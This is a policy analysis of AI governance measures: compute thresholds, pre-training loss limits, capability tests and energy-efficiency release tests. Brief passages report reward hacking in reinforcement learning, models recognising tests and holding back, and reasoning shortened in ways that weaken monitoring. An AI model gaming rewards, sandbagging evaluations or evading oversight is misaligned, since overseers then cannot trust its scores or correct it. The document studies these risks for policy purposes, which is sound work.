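Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support compute thresholds. Ansari explains in *Beyond Training* (2026) that Hooker thinks more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore methods that improve a model while it is running. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks how limited a threshold's purpose is.

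That reply addresses false alarms better than misses. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model pre-trained with 10²⁵ operations could then perform like one pre-trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. But they recommend counting only pre-training, because scaling laws describe pre-training and because fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute. Including that 1% would hardly change the total.

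Training compute still tracks capability among similar models, which is why Epoch AI could estimate compute from test scores with an average error of only a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI doesn't use that method for reasoning models, but a legal threshold applies the same figure to every kind of model, year after year.

The clearest evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some of the most capable models comes from Anthropic. McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer operations than that, and these include models that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ probably catches them, if Nesov's guess of about 7 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Opus 4 models is typical. Heim and Koessler's filter therefore still works at 10²⁵, although Hooker's criticism is right about 10²⁶.

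### How better methods weaken a fixed threshold

Algorithmic progress means improvements in model design, data and training methods that let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

**compute needed = compute needed today ÷ rᵗ**

The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match a model that takes 10²⁵ today:

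| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²³ | 8.0 × 10²² |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a developer could match the example model after three years with about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The EU would presume systemic risk for today's model, which took almost twice the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but not for the equally capable later model. The later model's chip time would cost about $520,000 instead of $14 million, or about $180,000 if chips also became 30% cheaper each year.

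The real rate is hard to establish, but Anthropic's disclosure allows a rough estimate. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. At least one Claude model that advanced the state of the art in 2026 took less than a fifth of that. The two releases were at most 17 months apart, which implies that the compute needed fell at least threefold a year. This comparison is crude because the models come from different companies, and Grok 4 may have used more compute than it needed even by the standards of 2025.

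The rate may also have risen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Better methods, larger training runs or both could explain this, and outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with loss plotted against training compute.

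**A fixed threshold covers more models behind the frontier as the largest training runs grow.** A threshold of 10²⁶ is now about a ninth of Epoch AI's largest estimate. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be 125 times as large in three years. The threshold would then be less than a thousandth of the largest run, and it would cover many models far behind the leaders. Sacks's objection to 10²⁵ is about this effect.

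Heim and Koessler recognise reasons both to raise the threshold as frontier models grow and to lower it as algorithms improve. Which change is right depends on what the law is meant to catch. The EU's standard rises with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. California's standard is a fixed amount of harm, so algorithmic progress favours lowering the threshold there, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is no safer when better models exist.

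### More computation at use

A model can also become more capable without any further training. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

A model that solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. For the example model, 50 answers of 5,000 tokens each take about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, a tiny fraction of the operations used to train it. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model may make the same mistake every time, and someone has to be able to recognise the right answer.

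Ansari lists four ways, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more computation than usual when the model runs. Only the last needs no additional training compute. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computation when it runs.

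Suppose the smaller model needs an extra 10¹⁷ operations for each task, enough for the example model to write about 6 million tokens. Its developer saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations in training and would have to run about a billion tasks before the extra operations cancelled out that saving. A company with many customers might use less compute overall with the larger model, but a criminal who needs help with a few tasks would be better off with the smaller one, which is below every threshold that applies to systemic risk.

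Ansari's review, published in September 2026, compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three base their thresholds on training, and none attaches an obligation to inference. The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, which the review didn't cover, also count only training. Developers of models above a threshold have duties after release, such as reporting incidents, but models below it don't trigger those duties, however much computation people use to run them. In the EU, the Commission could still designate such a model if it noticed the risk.

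The review assesses twenty mechanisms for governing inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Proposals in this field include identity checks on cloud customers, proof of which model answered a request, controls on what an agent can do, and checks of a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty as currently deployable, meaning only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, not that the mechanism would satisfy a regulator. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was stricter on the other two.

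The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari found none that would be adequate against a company or agency with the resources of a state. People who have a model's weights can remove its built-in restrictions by fine-tuning it and run it on their own machines, where cloud companies' controls don't apply. Identity checks are also harder for inference than for training. A large training run has one customer who rents thousands of chips for weeks, whereas inference involves a huge number of small requests that someone could spread across many accounts. Inspecting those requests also raises privacy problems that counting chips doesn't.

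Regulators could address part of the gap by testing models with as much computation as a determined user could afford. This would show what a small model can do with many attempts, but a regulator relying only on a compute threshold wouldn't know to test that model.

### Pre-training loss as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

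**loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)**

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this loss, so the two always rank models in the same order. If the next token after "I really like" is "chocolate" and a model gives it a probability of 50%, that token contributes 0.69 to the average. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

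OpenAI measured its models' loss on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the pace seen since February 2026, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

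Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. They would then set the next limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki gives no level or date for the first limit. Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would stop a company from going further for a time.

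The main advantage of loss over compute is that it reflects both larger runs and better pre-training methods. If a developer learns to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the operations, a limit at 0.70 still applies. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also provide older evidence that loss predicts ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they found that models with the same loss performed equally well on various tasks even if they differed in size and amount of training data. But those models used the same body of data, the same way of splitting text into tokens and the same basic design, which is rarely true of models from competing companies.

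### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal index, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The losses come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), a post on the Chinese technology blog 极客慢生活.

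| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, the score rose from 130 to 140 between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

The index belongs to a competitor of OpenAI, but other evidence supports the point. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Judged by loss, models would have barely improved during that period, yet the best score on a separate index that combines many tests began rising almost twice as fast, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped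 up*.

Training compute has much the same weakness. Epoch AI believes that training o1 took less than 10% more compute than training GPT-4o, so no practical compute threshold would have separated them. A compute limit, too, might well have stopped GPT-4.5, a larger model, before it stopped o3. Kaplan's examples are therefore reasons not to rely on either measure alone.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could very easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable.

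A subtler trick would be to make the model always give 20% of its probability to a meaningless extra token, which the software ignores. Every real token would keep 80% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln(0.8), or 0.22. A model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 0.98, about the level of GPT-3.5, while writing exactly the same text. An auditor who could inspect the model would easily catch this. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out any hidden ability. They warn that some cases would be unclear, such as a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once for legitimate reasons.

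Kaplan's third objection is that if a limit covers only pre-training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. During reinforcement learning, a model may find ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on cumulative compute weakens the incentive to shift toward reinforcement learning because it counts that stage too, although developers still gain by moving compute to whichever stage improves the model most.

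Kaplan would track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How far a loss limit would slow progress

If models keep improving at a fixed loss, a limit on loss can slow progress but not stop it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much it would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pre-trained version on text published after its training, then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the release date.

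At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that rise came from improvements that loss doesn't capture, with a 95% confidence range of 35% to 75%. If the pattern held under a limit, two years would bring roughly as much improvement as one year does now.

Ivanov calls this the most a limit could achieve, and doubts that the result applies to the leading closed models. Under a real limit, companies would probably move staff and chips from pre-training to post-training, which would raise the 6.9 points. A fixed loss limit therefore becomes less effective over time, as a fixed compute threshold does, though for a different reason.

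Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to improve their pre-training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that these unused improvements would build up. If the limit was later lifted, or if one company ignored it or stole another's methods, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because the delay itself is valuable and companies could tighten a weak standard later, but they would prefer other ways of slowing AI development.

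### Compute, loss and tests compared

| | Training compute | Pre-training loss | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the result | Before training | During pre-training, with a forecast beforehand | Mostly after training |
| Comparison between companies | Possible with one counting rule | Possible on the same text, with a correction for tokens | Possible with the same tools and computation per question |
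| What it misses | Better methods, most gains from post-training, computation at use | Gains from post-training, computation at use | Skills that nobody tests |
| Easiest way to game it | Move work outside the count, as in distillation | Lower the model's probabilities on purpose | Train on similar questions, or hold back during the test |

Average losses per token aren't directly comparable between companies whose models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic earlier. Dividing the total loss by the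 number of characters solves this. The companies would also need a shared set of test text. Each currently uses its own, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, a point Faisal (2026) attributes to Kaplan in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

The choice of test text may matter less than critics fear. Ivanov got much the same results with web pages, code and a mixture of other material, although only for open-weight models. Some critics suspect that OpenAI's recent acceleration partly reflects the use of code as test text, since newer models train on more code.

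Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know, but they stop distinguishing between models as scores near the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI cites MMLU, a once-standard test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. If a legal threshold relied on such a test, regulators would have to replace the test regularly, and each new test would make it harder to compare new models with older ones.

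Tests can also understate what a model can do. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises one may behave differently. A low score is easier to trust if compute and loss also suggest that the model is weak. If a developer reports a very large training run and an unusually low loss but poor test results, a regulator has good reason to test the model again with better prompts, more tools and more computation per question.

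## Efficiency limits in accepting and releasing a model

Before a developer releases an update or a customer accepts one, each has to decide whether the new version is good enough and cheap enough to run. An efficiency limit turns that decision into a test with a clear result. Small details, such as how many requests the chips handle at once, can change the result, so the people setting the limit should specify those details before they see any measurements.

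### Writing the test

Suppose a company runs a large model on servers with eight H100s each and currently uses 0.3 Wh per request. Its release test might look like this, with values invented for illustration:

| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Workload | 5,000 typical prompts, 64 at a time, with no fixed answer length |
| Hardware | The same server, software and number format for the old and new versions |
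| Measurement boundary | The whole server, multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 |
| Quality floor | 80% of tasks completed correctly |
| Safety floor | No more harmful answers than the old version |
| Energy limit | 0.33 Wh per request |
| Memory limit | 600 GB at the peak |
| Delay limit | 95% of answers finished within 20 seconds |
| Noise | Five runs, with a margin of twice the standard error |
| Exceptions | The head of operations may waive a cost limit in writing for 30 days |

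The company then applies this rule:

**release if every quality score − its margin ≥ its floor, and every cost + its margin ≤ its limit**

**reject if any quality score + its margin < its floor, or any cost − its margin > its limit**

If neither condition holds, the result is inconclusive and the company tests more prompts. It should also decide in advance when to stop testing and keep the old version. Otherwise, staff could repeat the test until a run passes by chance.

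Large batches save energy but make users wait, so without a delay limit a company could meet the energy limit by providing a slow service. The person who grants exceptions can waive a cost limit, for example to release an urgent security fix, but not the safety floor. Each waiver is written and has an expiry date, so that a temporary exception doesn't become the new standard.

*TIMEGATE* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model on only part of the data is less reliable when its score is near the release threshold. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to classify short texts, and partial and full tests led to the same release decision in 35 of 36 runs. In the exception, the model scored 80.3% against a threshold of 80%. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, close to the best model's score, and tested on only a tenth of the data, the decisions differed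 in 19% of cases. Their system therefore runs the full test whenever a partial result is within two percentage points of the threshold, and also at regular intervals.

Errors in the power sensors matter less if the company tests both versions on the same server, because most of the error affects both equally. But the company shouldn't compare each version only with the one before. If each weekly update added 2% to the energy per request, every update would stay within a limit of 10% per update, and energy use per request would still almost triple in a year. The fixed limit of 0.33 Wh would stop the fifth such update.

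### An update that adds 30%

Suppose an update makes the model's answers longer and raises energy from 0.30 to 0.39 Wh per request. The service handles 100 million requests a day:

0.09 Wh × 100 million = 9 MWh a day, or about 3,300 MWh a year

That is about nine times the 354 MWh of chip energy needed to pre-train the example model. If the 0.3 Wh includes servers and cooling, it is fairer to count them in pre-training too, which then takes 650 to 870 MWh, and the ratio falls to between four and five.

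A limit on training compute alone would miss this increase. A model that uses 0.3 Wh per request is probably much larger than the example, perhaps with 200 billion parameters. If its developer first trained it on 15 trillion tokens, an update on 100 billion more would take only 0.7% of the original training compute, which is within a 1% limit. The update would use roughly 110 to 145 MWh, including servers and cooling. The longer answers would use that much extra energy in about two weeks, and would keep adding to it while the version stayed in service.

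A limit on energy per token could miss it too, because each token might use almost as much energy as before. A test that cut every answer off at the same length would also miss it. The release test above rejects the update because it measures complete answers, and 0.39 Wh is well over the limit.

The company might still have a good reason to grant an exception. If the old version completes 60% of tasks and the new one completes at least 78%, energy per completed task doesn't rise.

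### The Retraining-Efficiency Score

Some companies retrain a model automatically and release the new version whenever it scores higher than the old one, however small the gain. Kandakatla (2026), in *The AI Accuracy Trap*, proposes blocking updates that cost too much for what they achieve. Kandakatla, an engineer at Ford Motor Credit, originally presented the method in the journal *IEEE Access*. It uses a Retraining-Efficiency Score (RES):

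**RES = gain in performance ÷ cost of training**

The cost can be money or time. If the score is below the company's minimum, a script discards the update and keeps the current model. Kandakatla reports that in thousands of experiments this cut the compute costs of unnecessary releases by nearly 50% without making forecasts less accurate.

Vikaspedia's *Framework for Resource Efficient Maintenance of Public Sector AI Systems* recommends a different formula to Indian government departments:

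**efficiency = benefit ÷ (benefit + cost)**

This formula ranks updates in the same order as the first, but it adds two quantities that may have different units. A gain of 2 percentage points for 10 hours of training scores 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or 0.17. If the department records the time in minutes, the same update scores 2 ÷ (2 + 600), or 0.003. With a minimum score of 0.1, the update would be accepted if the time were recorded in hours but blocked if it were recorded in minutes.

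Vikaspedia suggests requiring a gain of at least 2% for 10 hours of computing. Read as a minimum RES of 0.2 percentage points per hour, this gives some odd results:

| Update | Gain (points) | Training (hours) | RES | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny gain, very quick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Accept |
| Vikaspedia's example | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Accept |
| Large gain, slow | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | Block |
| Kandakatla's example | 0.2 | 100 | 0.002 | Block |
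| Safety fix | 0.09 | 10 | 0.009 | Block |

**Small gains.** The first update passes because it took only six minutes, but its gain may be noise. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 0.9 points. An update should therefore have to meet a minimum gain, set above the noise, as well as a minimum ratio.

The ratio also penalises long training runs, because improvement usually slows as training continues. *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture* (2024) divides the performance of small image models by the total energy used to train them so far. This ratio fell over the course of 50 passes through the data. A developer who tried to maximise it would stop training early, even if users needed a better model.

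The formula also leaves out how many people use the model. Kandakatla's example is a gain of 0.2% for 100 hours of computing, which would cost $3,200 on a server priced at $32 an hour. Suppose the gain cuts the error rate by 0.2 percentage points and each mistake costs one cent. With a million answers a week, the update saves about $1,000 a year and isn't worth its cost. With 100 million answers a day, it saves $2,000 a day and pays for itself in less than two days. Kandakatla advises companies to base the minimum on what accuracy is worth to them, but Regol and colleagues warn that the relative costs of retraining and poor performance can be hard to specify.

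**Safety fixes** fare worst under this rule. Suppose an update reduces harmful answers from 0.1% of requests to 0.01%. The gain is only 0.09 percentage points, so the rule blocks the update, even though it would prevent 90,000 harmful answers a day at 100 million daily requests. If the fix also lowered ordinary accuracy slightly, and the company measured only accuracy, the score would be negative and the update would fail any positive minimum. Safety fixes therefore need a separate test that doesn't weigh their benefit against the cost of training.

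Adjustable weights don't solve this problem. *How green is continual learning, really?* (2024) combines a model's accuracy and the energy used in an entire experiment into one score, with a separate weight for each. The weights show how much the researcher values saving energy, but a large saving can still make up for a loss of accuracy.

RES also comes too late to save the training cost, because the script calculates the score after the company has trained the model. Rejecting the model then saves only later work, such as security checks and deployment. A company could avoid the training as well by predicting its cost first, with a method such as PreIndex. Because RES measures only training cost, the update that adds 30% to the cost of every request would pass if its training cost was low and it improved accuracy enough.

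RES is therefore most useful as a filter for routine retraining, where the data has hardly changed and an update is unlikely to affect safety or running costs.

### Labels, standards and disclosure duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. Developers can do this with the *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice, where they report training energy in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures. If they can't estimate it because a cloud or hardware company hasn't given them the information they need, they may enter "N/A" and state what is missing. The energy figures go to the AI Office and national authorities on request, not to the public or to companies that build on the model.

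For inference, the developer reports operations rather than energy on the form. The developer chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and describes the hardware. For the example model, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations whether the chips serve one user or a hundred, but the energy can differ by a factor of about 55. If an update made answers 30% longer, the number of operations for 100,000 tokens would stay almost the same, so the form wouldn't show that answers had become longer.

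The Commission is considering going further. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that it has consulted companies on how to measure energy in both training and use, and on a possible energy and emissions label. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label. In October 2026, the European Ombudswoman closed an inquiry into the energy use of general-purpose models and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to her office's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

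In February 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, introduced a voluntary label called the AI Energy Score, with ratings for 166 models on ten tasks, according to its *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. Each test runs 1,000 items on H100 chips and counts only the energy the chips use. Hugging Face gives each model one to five stars relative to others tested on the same task, and compares text models only with those that need similar hardware. It recalculates the stars about every six months, so a model can lose stars when more efficient ones appear, even if its own energy use hasn't changed.

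The stars don't depend on a model's quality. The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists distilgpt2, a compressed version of a 2019 model, as the most efficient in one class of text models, at 1.31 Wh per 1,000 queries. Few customers would accept such a weak model today. The least efficient model in that class uses 62 times as much energy. Hugging Face says it divides the energy range into five equal bands, but it also says the 20% of models that use the least energy get five stars, which is a different method. With equal bands, a model could use 13 times as much energy as distilgpt2 and still get five stars. A buyer should look at the watt-hours as well as the stars.

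Hugging Face also offers sample contract terms that require suppliers to provide a score or detailed energy figures. The buyer may treat a large deviation from the score or figures as a breach of contract. The terms set no maximum for energy use, but a buyer could add one along with a minimum quality requirement, which would turn the rating into an efficiency limit.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware and software, lets companies report energy use through an optional power measurement called MLPerf Power. Niu and colleagues point out that its tests mostly cover single servers and relatively small models, often need expensive external meters, and rarely vary the batch size, context length or number format. MLPerf Power is better suited to choosing hardware than to checking whether an update to a language model has made it more expensive to run.

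International standards mainly provide methods. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, developed the Software Carbon Intensity specification, which became the standard ISO/IEC 21031 in 2024. Its formula is:

**carbon per use = (energy × emissions per kilowatt-hour + a share of emissions from making the hardware) ÷ number of uses**

The standard sets no maximum. An operator could apply the formula to each request, but the result might fall because the electricity became cleaner, even if the model used more energy. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* reports that ISO and IEC have also been drafting a standard on environmental sustainability in AI. The French communications regulator Arcep (2025) notes that the AI Act calls for standards on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models.

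| Instrument | Effect | Would it reveal the 30% increase? |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Discloses to authorities | No, if the task has a fixed number of tokens |
| Hugging Face's star rating | Ranks and publishes | Only if someone tests the update and answer length can vary |
| MLPerf Power | Discloses voluntarily | Only if someone tests the update on a similar workload |
| Software Carbon Intensity | Provides a method | Yes, if each request counts as one use and emissions per kilowatt-hour stay the same |

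### Whether any law sets a maximum

No jurisdiction appears to set a binding maximum on the energy a general-purpose model may use in training or per request. Binding limits for data centres exist or are under discussion. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, for example, included maximum PUE values.

In September 2026, the European Commission adopted an A-to-G rating for larger data centres, as CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* reports. Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards, with a public consultation open until 14 December and a legislative proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).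 Such standards could force operators to improve their buildings but wouldn't necessarily affect the models running in them. A model update that added 30% to the energy used by every request could leave a data centre's PUE unchanged.

EU law could eventually limit models directly. The Commission must report on progress towards standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models, and White & Case notes that these reports may recommend binding measures. The first report is due on 2 August 2028.

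*Addressing AI Energy Consumption*, from Tech Policy Press, comes closest to proposing a release test. It argues for extending the EU's ecodesign rules to software. When the article appeared, the EU was preparing rules that would stop software updates from worsening a product's performance, but they defined products as physical goods and so did not cover software sold on its own. If lawmakers extended the principle to AI models and counted energy use as performance, a developer would have to justify the 30% increase.

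Other proposals would require disclosure or limit total use. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring developers to disclose the energy each model uses for inference. It also proposes giving users the right to refuse unnecessary generative AI features and choose models with a lower environmental impact. An article in The Invading Sea (2025) suggests "compute budgets", especially for non-essential and entertainment uses, and compares them with company limits on printing or travel. These budgets would cap how much people use AI, so heavy use of even an efficient model could exceed them.

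### Gaming, rising use and pressure on safety

A developer could game a fixed test by training a model to give short answers to prompts like those in the test, or by sending such prompts to a smaller model. Keeping the prompts secret and replacing them regularly makes this harder. The operator can also compare the test result with its electricity meter readings after release. If a version that used 0.30 Wh per request in the test uses 0.39 Wh in service, 100 million requests a day will take 39 MWh instead of 30 MWh. A customer without access to those readings would need a contract that allows an audit.

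Efficiency limits may also fail to reduce total energy use. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* argues that as AI becomes cheaper and more efficient, demand will grow so much that total energy use rises. If energy per request falls by 30%, total use still rises if requests grow by more than 43%. The article predicts this growth rather than measuring it, and demand might have risen anyway. An efficiency limit still reduces the energy used per request, but a company or government that wants to hold down total use needs a separate energy budget.

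Cost limits could give developers a reason to test less, even though the energy saved is often tiny. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, testing on a tenth of the data used 89% less energy, but this saved only about 0.41 Wh per version tested, less than the energy used by two requests to the service above. Safety tests can require far more computing than this simple classification task, and experts' time costs even more. The easiest solution is to exclude testing from the cost limit and require a minimum amount of it.

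Reasoning is harder to exempt because it adds to the energy used for every answer. Wilhelm and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning almost quadrupled a small model's accuracy in mathematics but raised it by only about 1% in the humanities. A single energy limit for both subjects would either prevent useful reasoning or allow a lot of waste, so developers need separate limits for different kinds of task. They can sometimes meet a strict limit without accepting worse answers, because a larger model answering directly was more accurate at mathematics than the small one with reasoning and used far less energy.

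Written reasoning can also help people notice misconduct by a model. Shortening it to save energy might make the model harder to monitor, even if its test scores stayed the same. The safety floor should therefore include a check that monitors can still detect known problems.

### Efficient models and compute thresholds

A developer that meets an efficiency limit by using less computation may also fall below a compute threshold and escape scrutiny. In the earlier distillation example, releasing the student instead of the teacher would greatly reduce energy use. Under the Commission's counting rule, it would also lower the released model's total from above 10²⁵ operations to far below that number.

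The effect depends on which cost the developer has to reduce. A limit on training cost encourages training runs that stay below the threshold. A limit on running cost can instead encourage longer training runs, because a small model trained on more data can match the quality of a larger one. The example model takes about as much training compute as a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, but only about a ninth as much compute per token to run. If its developer trained it for longer, its running costs would stay the same, but its training total would move closer to the threshold.

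One way to adjust for efficient methods comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which describes a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Researchers look for a smaller, improved model that outperforms a larger one without the improvement, then compare their training compute:

**compute-equivalent gain ≥ larger model's training compute ÷ smaller model's training compute**

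If an improved version of the example model outperforms an unimproved model trained with 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, the improvement is equivalent to increasing training compute at least tenfold. A regulator could multiply a developer's declared total by this gain before comparing it with the threshold. But the gain can differ between tasks, so a figure based on mathematics might be a poor indicator of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

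A developer can reduce the conflict without waiting for a new threshold, because release tests already measure quality. The developer could require new tests for dangerous abilities before releasing any update that raises quality scores by more than a set amount, even if the update passes every efficiency limit.
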